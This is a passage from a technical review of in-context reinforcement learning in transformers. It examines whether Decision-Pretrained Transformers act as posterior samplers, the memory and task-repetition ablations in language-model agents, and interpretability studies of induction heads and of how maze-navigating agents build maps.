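The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the network fits the training distribution exactly, so for every possible dataset it outputs the true probability that each action is optimal. The second is that the actions in the training datasets depend only on what their collector had observed, not on hidden knowledge of the task. Lee and colleagues call such datasets compliant. Random pulls and runs of Thompson sampling are compliant, but an expert's demonstrations are not.

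For a bandit the proof is short. Let $P(\tau)$ be the frequency of task $\tau$ in training, and let the record $D$ contain pulls $a_i$ and rewards $r_i$. If the network $M$ fits exactly, its probability for an arm is the posterior probability that the arm is best:

$$M(a\mid D)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid D)\;\mathbf 1[a\text{ is best in }\tau].$$

By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\tau\mid D)\;\propto\; P(\tau)\prod_i \Pr(a_i\mid D_{i-1},\tau)\,\Pr(r_i\mid a_i,\tau),$$

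where $D_{i-1}$ is the record before pull $i$. In a compliant dataset, the factor for the choice of $a_i$ is the same for every task, so it cancels. What remains is the posterior that a Thompson sampler computes. The two agents therefore choose each arm with equal probability after any record, and if this holds at every step, it also holds for whole runs. The factor that cancels is the one that causes self-delusion when a model mistakes its own choices for an informed actor's.

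In tasks with states, a posterior sampler keeps to one sampled task for a whole episode, whereas an ordinary DPT samples again at every step and might turn back halfway to a goal. The theorem covers a modified DPT that also receives the states and actions of the current episode and treats those actions as optimal for the task, which keeps it to one sampled task until the episode ends. Lee and colleagues used the ordinary DPT in their experiments and describe it as an approximation. In a bandit, an episode is a single pull, so the two versions are the same.

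The bandit experiments supported the claim. Lee and colleagues trained a DPT on five-armed bandits with average payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The training records contained up to 500 pulls by random policies. Given such records from 200 new bandits, the DPT chose arms as well as Thompson sampling. When it started with an empty record and chose its own pulls, its regret over 500 pulls matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. It also did well with noise levels absent from training and with rewards of only 0 or 1.

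In another experiment, each of the ten arms had a fixed pair of features $\phi(a)$ and an average payoff of $\theta^\top\phi(a)$, where $\theta$ was a pair of hidden numbers that changed with every task. Pulling one arm thus gave information about the others. The training records came from a Thompson sampler that ignored this connection. The DPT had much lower regret than that sampler and nearly matched LinUCB, a form of UCB that is given the features in advance. A model that imitated the recorded pulls could not have done so well. The theorem explains the result, because the optimal labels reflect how the payoffs are connected even when the pulls do not.

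Breaking the compliance assumption also changed the agent's behaviour. When Lee and colleagues added extra pulls of the best arm to the training records, the resulting DPT behaved like a lower-confidence-bound rule, which subtracts the bonus from each average and so avoids rarely tried arms. In such records, an arm that is pulled often is likely to be a good one.

But these comparisons used regret, and agents that choose arms differently can have similar regret. If two arms have average rewards of 0.80 and 0.79, choosing the worse one a hundred times reduces the total reward by only 1 on average. The Thompson sampler in the comparison also differed slightly from the one in the theorem, because it assumed a bell-shaped prior when the arms' average rewards were spread evenly. Researchers still use the theorem to explain trained agents. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) cites it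 as rigorous proof that this kind of training leads a transformer to form a posterior implicitly, sample a task and follow that task's optimal policy.

### Why exact posterior sampling would be task inference

A posterior sampler that uses the distribution of training tasks as its prior is doing task inference, because it can only choose among tasks in that distribution.

The ten-armed experiment illustrates the limit. An exact posterior sampler for that family assumes that two numbers determine all ten payoffs. If one arm in a new bandit pays far more than its features allow, none of the sampler's hypotheses fit. It has to treat the high rewards as noise or change its estimate of $\theta$, which also changes its estimates for the other arms, and it may settle on the wrong arm permanently. Plain UCB would eventually find the good arm because it estimates each arm separately.

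Training on a broader family of tasks allows more adaptation. Lee and colleagues also trained a DPT on versions of Dark Room with the goal in a fixed corner and the effects of the actions shuffled. Given 100 recorded steps from each of 20 held-out shufflings, it worked out the controls for all of them. An agent trained this way can pass the rewired-controls test by task inference alone.

### How much data the claim needs

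Real networks have limited data and fit it imperfectly. For agents that act for $T$ steps, with rewards between −1 and 1, Lin and colleagues proved that with probability $1-\delta$ the gap in expected total reward between a trained transformer and the rule it should imitate is at most a constant times

$$T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

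Here $n$ is the number of training records, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the model class, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best model in the class is from the rule. $\mathcal R$ measures how much the rule differs from the policy that collected the records. AD imitates the policy that collected its records, so its $\mathcal R$ is 1.

A DPT should imitate Thompson sampling, but its records may come from random pulls. If a random policy chose evenly among five arms and Thompson sampling kept to one, $\mathcal R$ would be $5^T$, or about $10^{14}$ after 20 pulls. The bound would then guarantee nothing with any realistic amount of data, though a trained network may do much better than the bound.

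One way to reduce the mismatch is to include the model's own choices in its training records. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) describes a method that does this in a second phase of training. The model's choices gradually approached those of the optimal decision rule as training went on.

### The 2026 test of posterior sampling

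In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether trained DPTs are posterior samplers by comparing them with Thompson sampling on regret and total variation distance. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two agents' choice probabilities. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the agents have no possible choice in common. It is 2/3 for the Thompson sampler and the frequency copier in the earlier two-armed example.

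A distance above zero could just mean that the network has a different prior, so Chen and colleagues looked for conditions that a posterior sampler must meet whatever its prior. Their definition of a posterior sampler is broader than Thompson sampling and covers any agent that updates beliefs about a hidden parameter by Bayes' rule and chooses its actions in a fixed way given that parameter.

The first condition is that the agent's choices depend only on the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm, or on the corresponding sums over features when arms share hidden numbers. Chen and colleagues altered records in two ways that kept these totals the same. They sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward, or replaced each arm's rewards with its average plus random noise that summed to zero. For each batch of 5,000 records, they tested whether the alteration changed the average probability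 of choosing each arm.

The second condition, the martingale property, concerns what the agent expects to believe later. In the two-armed example, the Thompson sampler chose arm B with probability 11/12. If it now pulls B, it expects a reward with probability 3/4. A reward would raise its probability of choosing B to 21/22, and no reward would lower it to 53/66. The expected value is

$$\frac34\cdot\frac{21}{22}+\frac14\cdot\frac{53}{66}=\frac{11}{12},$$

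which is where it started. An agent that could predict the direction in which its own beliefs would move should already have moved them. To test this, Chen and colleagues had a model continue a record with its own predicted pulls and rewards, 5,000 times over, and compared its average choice probabilities afterwards with those at the start.

An ordinary DPT does not predict rewards, so it cannot continue a record by itself. Chen and colleagues added two variants that predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward. GDPT predicts the next pull and reward in a record of Thompson sampling, much as AD predicts the next action of its source algorithm.

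They trained all three on five-armed bandits with Gaussian rewards, five-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, and ten-armed bandits whose payoffs depend on two hidden numbers. Each five-armed training set contained 80,000 bandits, and the ten-armed set contained 800,000. The transformers had four layers and used vectors of 32 numbers, the same size as Lee and colleagues' bandit model. The tests used records of 25 to 500 pulls, some supplied from outside and some collected by the model. They counted a test as failed when the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the condition held, was below 0.05.

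| Model | What it predicts | Tests of altered records failed | Martingale tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | Best arm | 56 of 56 | Cannot be run |
| DPT′ | Best arm and its reward | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | Next pull and its reward | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Most of the failures were by a wide margin. The DPT's highest p-value was about 0.0002, and many were below $10^{-100}$. GDPT passed twice, both times on bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 and when given records it had collected itself, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

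GDPT failed these tests even though its regret on the Gaussian bandits closely followed Thompson sampling's. When Chen and colleagues gave it records it had not generated, its choices were about as good as Thompson sampling's, but the total variation distance stayed above zero. Similar performance therefore does not establish that an agent is sampling from a posterior.

Sensitivity to the order of the pulls cannot fully explain these failures. For the Gaussian bandits, Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that order could not affect their output. They removed the information about position, let every pull attend to every other, and averaged the results. Sorting the record then made no difference, but both models still failed every test with replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test. Another possible cause is that the networks give extra weight to unusually high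 rewards, which would make them react to the replacement even though the totals stayed the same.

### What is left of the 2023 claim

Chen and colleagues conclude that these models may not behave as posterior samplers in practice. The evidence against exact posterior sampling is strong, but the p-values do not measure how far the models depart from it. A test with 5,000 records can detect a very small average difference.

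The altered records were also unusual. In a sorted record the rewards rise from start to finish, which almost never happens in ordinary play. The replacement noise had a standard deviation of about 0.58, nearly twice that of the Gaussian rewards in training. An exact posterior sampler would be unaffected, but a network that approximated one on ordinary records might make errors on these.

The martingale tests avoid this problem because the model writes the continuation itself, but they have others. The tests started from only one record of each length for each kind of bandit and each way of collecting records. DPT′ also predicts the reward of the best arm, which tends to be higher than the expected reward of an arm that may not be the best. For example, if five arms have payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and nothing is known about them yet, the expected reward is 5/6 for the best arm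 and 1/2 for a randomly chosen one. Even an ideal DPT′ would therefore generate rewards that were too high and could fail the test. GDPT's failures are better evidence because it learns from the rewards that followed each pull.

The tests do not contradict the theorem, which describes a network that fits its training distribution exactly. They show that networks of the size Lee and colleagues used, trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of tasks, do not fit that closely. The theorem therefore does not justify the conclusion in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* that a trained DPT is a posterior sampler. The experiments support the weaker claim that a trained DPT can earn about as much as a Thompson sampler on bandits like those it was trained on.

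The failures also don't suggest that the models copy their context or have a general learning rule, because an agent that inferred its task with slightly biased arithmetic would fail the same tests. Such an agent would also be compatible with the close match to Bayes-optimal agents that Mikulik and colleagues found on two-armed bandits. In the examples they plotted, the match continued for ten pulls beyond the 20 used in training. Mikulik and colleagues measured the size of the differences on ordinary runs, whereas Chen and colleagues tested for any systematic difference on records of up to 500 pulls.

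## Shortening the memory and ending the repetition of tasks

Another way to study an agent is to remove something it should need and see whether it still improves. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) did this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model they fine-tuned by Q-learning on bandits and Frozen Lake grids. The agent got no bonus for trying new things, but they expected it to explore anyway if tasks repeated, the agent remembered earlier episodes, and training credited an action with the rewards of later episodes. They removed each of these three conditions in turn.

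### Task blocks and two discounts

The agent faces the same task for a block of episodes. After each episode the task changes with probability $1/n$, so a block lasts $n$ episodes on average. The agent reads the most recent $X$ tokens of its record (tokens are the small units into which a language model divides its input). In the bandit, an episode is one pull of one of three arms. In Frozen Lake, the agent cannot see the map and receives a reward of $1/t$ for reaching the goal in $t$ steps, so shorter routes give a higher reward.

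Training moves the estimated value of each action towards the reward $r$ plus a discounted value for what follows:

$$r+\begin{cases}\gamma_{\text{step}}\max_{a'}Q(C',o',a') & \text{if the episode continues}\\[2pt] \gamma_{\text{episode}}\max_{a'}Q(C',o',a') & \text{if a new episode of the same block follows}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if the block ends}\end{cases}$$

Exploration can be worthwhile under this rule because the next context $C'$ contains the result of the action. Suppose arm A is known to give a reward of 1 60% of the time, and arm B is untried, with every reward probability equally likely. Pulling B once lowers expected reward by 0.1. Half the time B gives a reward, which raises its estimated reward probability to 2/3, and the agent gains 0.067 on each later pull by switching to B. The average gain is therefore 0.033 per later pull, so trying B is worthwhile if the total weight on later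 pulls is more than three.

A pull $k$ episodes ahead has weight $(\gamma_{\text{episode}}(1-1/n))^k$. With $\gamma_{\text{episode}}=0.9$, the weights of the later pulls add up to 6.7 when $n$ is 30 and 1.5 when $n$ is 3. With $\gamma_{\text{episode}}=0$, later pulls have no weight, and the agent should choose A.

### The scores

Rentschler and Roberts scaled the results so that random play scores 0 and an oracle, which always takes the best action, scores 1. Unless the table lists another value, $n$ is 30, $X$ is 1,024 and $\gamma_{\text{episode}}$ is 0.9.

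| Setting | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Blocks of 10 episodes on average | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Blocks of 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Blocks of 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Window of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Window of 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Window of 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Window of 32 | −0.052 | Not reported |
| No credit between episodes | Little change | 0.408 |

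Thompson sampling scored 0.614 on the standard bandit. Rentschler and Roberts were not surprised that their agent did better, since Thompson sampling is designed for the long run and explores too much when few pulls are left. The bandit agent also did slightly better with 256 tokens than with 1,024, although the error ranges overlap. A longer window holds more pulls of earlier bandits, which don't help with the current one.

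The score of zero in the bandit with one-episode blocks follows from the design. Every pull is on a new bandit, so the record contains nothing about the current arms, and no agent could beat random choice unless some arm positions were better on average. An agent with a single attempt also has no reason to explore. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* describes the rational choice in that case as the action "currently believed to be best". The score therefore does not distinguish an agent that stopped exploring from one that explored but had no chance to use the result.

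### Exploration without long-term credit

Rentschler and Roberts were surprised that the bandit agent did about as well with $\gamma_{\text{episode}}=0$. With this setting, the agent is trained to value each arm only by its immediate payoff. Yet its choices varied at first and became more consistent with experience, much like those of a Thompson sampler.

Rentschler and Roberts's explanation is "pseudo-Thompson sampling", in which fluctuations in the network's output replace the random draws that a Thompson sampler makes from its posterior. The network outputs a fixed value for each arm in a given context, but contexts are long and chaotic, and small differences between them may raise or lower the output seemingly at random. If these fluctuations are large when there is little evidence and shrink as it accumulates, choosing the arm with the highest value resembles Thompson sampling. Rentschler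 and Roberts acknowledge that they have not established this mechanism theoretically.

Training does little to encourage this behaviour. Q-learning penalises the squared error of the network's estimates, and random variation in an estimate adds its variance to that error. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) produced useful randomness deliberately, by feeding random bits into the network's input and choosing a training objective that made the network use them. Any pseudo-Thompson sampling in the bandit agent would be an accidental by-product of imperfect training.

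Rentschler and Roberts measured how much the agent's choices varied across repeated trials on one bandit, but each trial began with a different set of random episodes in the context. A greedy agent's choices would also vary, because different arms would look best in different sets, so the variation alone doesn't show whether the agent was greedy.

A greedy agent can also do well in this bandit. Suppose that payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an untried arm has an expected payoff of 1/2. After $w$ wins in $k$ pulls the estimate is $(w+1)/(k+2)$, so a greedy agent moves on as soon as an arm's losses outnumber its wins. An arm with payoff $p$ above 1/2 has probability $(2p-1)/p$ of never reaching that point. Averaged over all payoffs, the agent has a 31% chance of staying for good with each new arm it tries, and a 67% chance of doing so with one of the three. The arm it stays with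 has an average payoff of 0.81. Such an agent tries new arms because its estimates for the old ones fall below 1/2, and it needs neither long-term credit nor random draws.

Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions in order to gain information, but they measure it mainly by total reward, which cannot show why an agent chose an action. A better test would use many records with the same wins and losses for each arm and vary only details that should not matter. Suppose every record contained two rewards in six pulls of the first arm and two rewards in two pulls of the second, as in the earlier bandit example. A Thompson sampler would pick the first arm in about one record out of twelve, but a greedy agent would never pick it.

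In Frozen Lake, removing credit between episodes lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that pseudo-Thompson sampling becomes less accurate when the network has to estimate rewards many steps ahead. A simpler explanation for much of the remaining 0.408 is that an agent that has not found the goal can earn a reward in the current episode by searching for it, so it has a reason to search even without credit from later episodes. Credit between episodes adds a reason to take risks, such as stepping onto an unknown square that may be a hole or looking for a shorter route when the agent already knows a longer one.

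The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper appears to give two different scores for the same setting. Its tables give 0.670, but its text puts the agent 55.2% of the way from random play to the oracle. If the agent started from 0.552, the drop would be about half as large. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) also found that the usefulness of long-term credit depends on the task. Its agents did better at Minesweeper with a larger discount factor between episodes, such as 0.9, but the best factor differed across environments.

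### How many episodes Algorithm Distillation needs

Laskin and colleagues had shortened the memory of their AD agents three years earlier by training separate models with windows of different lengths. Improvement began to appear when the window held about one episode, but the agents needed two to four episodes to become nearly optimal.

According to the paper's text, this experiment used Dark Room, but the figure caption names Dark Key-to-Door. The caption is more likely to be right, because most of the paper's other experiments on design choices used Key-to-Door, and its attention plots show a 200-step window, exactly four 50-step episodes. If so, two to four episodes would be 100 to 200 steps, compared with 40 to 80 in Dark Room.

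Laskin and colleagues predicted that AD would need several episodes in its window, because a shorter window cannot show a policy improving. An agent that only recalls the key's location would also need a window of about that length. Suppose the window holds exactly 50 steps and the agent found the key at step 10 of the last episode. After ten steps of the new episode, the record of the key has dropped out of the window. The agent starts in a random cell, up to 16 steps from the key, so it will sometimes lose this record before it reaches the key. A second episode in the window prevents this. Further episodes protect against a failed episode, since an agent with a short window that misses the key once may lose its only record of it.

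### What a shorter window can rule out

An agent that replays a route, recalls a goal, infers its task or runs a general learning rule needs a record of its current task. All four should therefore fail when the window is too short or the task changes after every episode. These experiments show that the improvement depends on memory and repetition, and they rule out a fixed skill that ignores the history, but they cannot distinguish among these four explanations.

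Success with a short window is more informative, because it rules out methods that need a long record. The bandit agent with 64 tokens still scored 0.547. Each pull probably takes several tokens, so late in a block of 30 pulls this agent could no longer see all its earlier results or compute the totals that Thompson sampling uses. It may not have needed those totals. If payoffs are spread evenly, an agent that remembers only its last pull, repeats it if it was rewarded, and otherwise picks an arm at random scores about 0.54 in the long run.

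An agent's recent choices can, however, carry information about results that have left the window. If an agent has pulled arm A ten times in a row, it probably started because earlier results favored A. A model trained on learning histories, as AD is, can learn to use this information by copying its own recent choices. Rentschler and Roberts trained their agent entirely on records of random actions, where earlier choices carry no such information, so it had no opportunity to learn this copying.

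A longer window does not guarantee improvement. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which replaced the transformer with a network suited to long sequences, reports that very long contexts can make AD competitive with a leading method that learns through its own actions. Agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners also need memory, but longer windows helped them less in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026). On one difficult layout, AD's score fell from −7.9 with a window of 500 steps to −8.8 with 2,000. DPT's rose from −15.9 to −8.7, but windows of up to 10,000 steps brought only modest further gains.

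Changing the window can also hurt an agent's performance for reasons unrelated to what it remembers. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two agents in a version of Dark Room with safety costs. One had trained on sequences of about 10 episodes and the other on about 50, and both were tested with the longer window. In episode 10, the first agent had the higher return, 0.834 against 0.751. By episode 50, its return had fallen to 0.532, while the other's had reached 0.980. The first agent had more information by then, but its context had grown longer than any in its training.

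### Random episodes before the test

Before each test, Rentschler and Roberts filled the agent's context with episodes of random actions. They do not state whether these episodes came from the test task. If so, the agent began with exploration it had not done itself, which could partly explain its lead over Thompson sampling.

In the researchers' earlier paper, *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, the Frozen Lake agent did poorly unless they forced it to explore. It avoided holes but often walked the same loop until time ran out. During testing, they therefore replaced all of its actions with random ones at first, then reduced the share to zero over the first 20 episodes. The random moves supplied some of the exploration, but they also exaggerated the agent's improvement, since returns usually rise as an agent makes fewer random moves. As one remedy, they suggested rewarding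 actions for their effect on later episodes, which $\gamma_{\text{episode}}$ does in the newer work.

The published results suggest that the random episodes came from other bandits. In the bandit task, the agent's first choices varied widely from trial to trial. A full window of random pulls from the same bandit would usually have revealed the best arm, and the first choices would have agreed.

The Frozen Lake evidence is harder to interpret. On the one map for which Rentschler and Roberts show the agent's movements, it never reached the goal in the first three episodes of ten trials. It could still have had information about the map from earlier random episodes. The start is next to two holes, and a random walk from there reaches the goal only about once in 200 episodes, so a few dozen random episodes on the same map would have revealed the nearby holes but probably not the goal. Holes account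 for 9% of the agent's time steps in those first episodes, compared with more than a quarter for a random walker. The agent may have learned from the random episodes where the holes were, or it may have fallen less often because it spent so much time walking into walls.

Whether the random episodes came from the test map also affects how to interpret the memory experiment. If they did, the agent had fewer of them in a window of 256 tokens than in one of 1,024, so the fall from 0.670 to 0.120 reflects both less memory and less exploration data supplied to the agent. Starting every agent with an empty context would separate the two effects.

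## Inside the network: how maze agents use their context

Different computations can lead to the same choices, so behavioural tests leave some doubt about how an agent works. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) propose comparing a trained model with several known algorithms on histories where those algorithms would act differently, but they caution that even a clear match does not identify a unique algorithm inside the model. Some researchers have therefore examined the networks themselves, reading information from their internal activity and disabling parts to see which abilities disappear.

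### A circuit that copies

One of the simplest circuits that researchers have found in transformers copies from the context. Suppose a language model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next word, because "sat" came after "cat" the first time. (A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer.) Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how this takes two heads in different layers:

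1. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" now also carries the information that "cat" came before.
2. The second head, the induction head, starts from the latest "cat" and looks for positions that carry "cat" as their previous token. It finds "sat" and raises its probability.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because "sat" and the second "cat" share no information until the first head has run.

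Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where phrases memorised in training don't help. When they disabled the induction heads in small models, the models' predictions improved much less as the context grew. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but still retrieves tokens by matching repeated sequences.

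Applied to an agent's record, this circuit would replay past actions. An agent that returned to a cell in Dark Room would find its earlier visit in the record and repeat the action it took then.

Copying from many matches at once comes closer to inference. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which the probability of each token depended only on the token before it. These probabilities changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to estimate them from the context. After training, the second layer attended to all the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Suppose that, in a sequence of As and Bs, B has been followed by A three times and by B once. If all probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate that A comes next is

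$$\frac{3+1}{4+2}=\frac23,$$

which is the formula that Ortega and colleagues used for their coin. The trained networks came close to this optimum. A copying circuit can therefore carry out task inference when the task is to estimate how often one thing follows another.

### Building the circuit into Algorithm Distillation

In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues built a copying circuit into an AD agent instead of relying on training to produce one. The circuit, an n-gram induction head, compares the latest run of $n$ consecutive tokens with earlier runs in the window and attends to what followed the matches. The matching is fixed, but training determines how the network uses the result. They took the design from *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), which reports that such heads lowered a transformer's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 6.7%.

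Each token in the agent's record combined an action, the reward it earned and the state it led to, so a match on the current cell can retrieve all three from an earlier visit. The rest of the network could then replay the action, or repeat it only if it had earned a reward.

Zisman and colleagues tested the agent in Dark Room, Key-to-Door and three-dimensional versions of both. In the three-dimensional versions, the agent received images instead of coordinates. Two images of the same place are rarely identical, so a separate network first reduced each image to 16 code numbers, and the head matched two images only if all 16 numbers were the same.

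The built-in n-gram heads made training less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. In Dark Room, with 60 training goals and 1,000 learning histories, the researchers expected to find a near-optimal agent with these heads after trying just over 20 random combinations of settings. For plain AD, they needed more than 400. In Key-to-Door, after training on only 100 pairs of key and door positions, the agent with n-gram heads came close to the best possible return on new pairs, while plain AD levelled off well below it.

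They put the saving in data at a factor of 27, from

$$\frac{2048\times2000\times50}{750\times200\times50}=\frac{204.8\text{ million steps}}{7.5\text{ million steps}}\approx 27.$$

The larger number describes the dataset that Laskin and colleagues used, which came from a different source algorithm and may have been bigger than AD needed. The comparison on the same 100 tasks is better evidence that the heads help.

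A control experiment in the three-dimensional Dark Room showed that the benefit came from correct matches and not just from an extra layer. When Zisman and colleagues shuffled the matches so that the head retrieved the wrong steps, the agent scored 0.51, close to plain AD's 0.52. With correct matches, it scored about 0.7. Matching up to three consecutive steps was hardly better than matching one (0.76 against 0.74), which suggests that the agent benefited mainly from finding out what had happened at its current location.

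### Copying as a stage in training

These results show that copying helps an AD agent acquire its in-context ability, but they don't show that the trained agent merely copies, because Zisman and colleagues measured returns and did not examine what the rest of the network did with the retrieved steps. Neither agent could generalise from only ten goals in Dark Room, so even an agent with a ready-made copying circuit needed more variety in its training tasks.

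The built-in heads might help partly because training often reaches a simpler solution first. Edelman and colleagues trained networks that began by giving every token the same probability, then predicted tokens by how often each had appeared in the context, and only later took the preceding token into account. When the researchers changed the training sequences so that these frequencies were useless, the networks learned the better solution sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. An AD agent may likewise spend much of its training repeating its most common actions before it starts to use what happened in each cell, and built-in heads would shorten that stage.

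Copying may also be a step towards representing the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads in 12 language models with function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task illustrated by a prompt's examples. Adding this representation to a model's activity can make the model perform the task without examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads harmed learning from examples little more than disabling random heads did, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed active. Disabling function-vector heads did much more harm.

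Many of these function-vector heads started as induction heads earlier in training, and none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying makes the more abstract mechanism easier to learn. If something similar happens in AD agents, replay would be an early stage in learning task inference. Nobody has yet tracked individual heads in an AD agent to find out.

### Mazes with unfamiliar codes

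Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined how trained agents use the records in their context. They trained small three-layer transformers in the same way as a DPT, with the best action always as the target. One network learned to navigate five-by-five grids and another tree-shaped mazes.

The grids had no inner walls and one rewarded cell. The agent observed each cell as a code of ten numbers, not as coordinates, and the codes changed from task to task. Neighbouring cells had similar codes, but the agent could not tell a cell's position from its code alone. To use the record, the network had to infer positions from the moves between cells.

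The trees had up to seven levels, with the reward at one of the leaves. From each node the agent could stay or move to the parent, the left child or the right child. The training trees lacked some branches, while the test tree was complete, with 127 nodes. The codes were again new in every task.

A separate program collected the record by walking at random, with a few adjustments to make it explore more like an animal. The record stores each step as what Fang and Rajan call a memory token, which contains a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The record ends with a query token that contains only the agent's current state, and the network predicts the best action from that state. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the network processes the memory tokens without access to the state in the query token.

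Fang and Rajan tested the grid agent from cells that had appeared in the record and were at least six steps from the goal. Once the record contained a single reward, the agent's return was close to the maximum, and further rewards added little. Ordinary Q-learning, trained on the same record until its estimates stopped changing, did much worse. But Q-learning started with no knowledge of grids, so the comparison shows the value of what the transformer had learned in training, not that the transformer had a better general method of learning.

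To test whether the agent was replaying recorded actions, the researchers gave it a record of one roundabout route to the goal and started it from the same place. The agent took a shortest route in over 60% of the tests, compared with about 2% for random choices. Its route often crossed cells absent from the record, so it could not have been repeating recorded actions.

Neighbouring cells have similar codes, which may have helped with these shortcuts, because an unvisited cell's code partly indicates which visited cells are nearby. Fang and Rajan also trained an agent on codes without this similarity and found similar internal patterns, but they tested this mainly in the tree mazes, which have no shortcuts.

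### Reading a map from the network's activity

An agent that takes shortcuts must have some information about where cells lie relative to one another. Fang and Rajan looked for this information in the activity of the query token, a list of 512 numbers at each layer. They reduced the list to the two dimensions that captured most of its variation and plotted one point for each cell. The points formed no clear pattern with one step in the record, but they formed a recognisable map of the grid with 250 steps.

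Removing all the rewards from the record hardly changed the map. The network therefore learned the layout from the moves alone and needed the reward only to locate the goal.

The researchers then used decoding, which tests whether a simple calculation can recover a fact from a network's activity. They fitted a weighted sum of the 512 numbers to predict each cell's horizontal and vertical position, and tested it on grids they had not used for fitting. By the second layer, the combined error was less than one cell. The same method recovered the angle from the agent to the goal. Angles just below 180 degrees and just above −180 degrees point in almost the same direction, so the researchers predicted the sine and cosine and converted these back into an angle.

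Because one formula worked in different grids, the network must have represented the same position in much the same way each time, whatever the cell's code. The edges of the grid probably helped the network do this, because a move that leaves the agent where it was reveals a boundary. Corner cells, which touch two boundaries, were easier to decode than interior cells.

Decoding shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) found signals in language models' activity that could have driven learning from errors in context, but the models did not use them when they produced text. Showing that a network uses information requires changing its inputs or activity and observing the effect on its decisions.

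### Which memories the decision depends on

An agent that planned its route when it had to decide would have to use memories of the places between itself and the goal. Fang and Rajan tested in two ways whether agents do this.

The first was attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. They used a method called integrated gradients. Let $x$ be the record, $x'$ a version with the actions erased, and $F$ the network's output for the best action. The contribution of input $i$ is

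$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The calculation gradually restores the actions as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1 and adds up how strongly the output responds to each one. In both kinds of maze, steps near the agent and near the goal contributed a lot, while steps in between contributed little or nothing. However, $x$ and $x'$ differ only in the recorded actions, so the formula assigns no contribution to a step that matters only because of the places or reward it contains.

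The second test, attention masking, does not have this limitation. The researchers blocked the query token from attending to any memory that involved a chosen place, and measured how much worse the network's prediction became. In the grid, blocking places midway along the route had almost no effect. Blocking places near the agent or the goal made the prediction worse, but only when it was done in the second layer. In the tree mazes, too, the network did not need memories of the places in between.

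Together these results are good evidence against step-by-step planning when the agent has to act, but they are less conclusive about planning in general. Masking one layer at a time might leave the network another way to get the same information, and the test did not stop the memory tokens from exchanging information before the query arrived.

Fang and Rajan also looked for learned values. The value of a state $s$ is $\gamma^{d(s)}$, where $d(s)$ is the number of steps from $s$ to the goal. In the grid, they could decode this accurately from the network's activity, but they could decode a version based on straight-line distance even more accurately. The two versions differ because the agent cannot move diagonally. For example, a cell four columns from the goal in the same row and a cell two columns and two rows away are both four steps from the goal, so with $\gamma=0.8$ both have a value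 of 0.41. The straight-line version gives 0.41 for the first and 0.53 for the second. Since the straight-line version fitted better, what looked like value may just have been a by-product of the map.

In the tree mazes, the decoded values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide an agent from most of the maze. The evidence for value learning is therefore weak in both cases, although the network could have stored values in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Some other transformers do use value-like signals. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) found that disabling one such signal in the language model Llama 3 70B made the model worse at a simple reinforcement learning task.

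### How the agent crosses a grid

From these tests, Fang and Rajan infer that the grid agent works in three steps:

1. It links neighbouring steps in the record to build a map.
2. It computes the angle from its own position to the goal.
3. It moves in the direction closest to that angle.

Suppose that the goal is three columns to the right of the agent and two rows up. The angle is

$$\arctan\frac{2}{3}\approx 34^\circ$$

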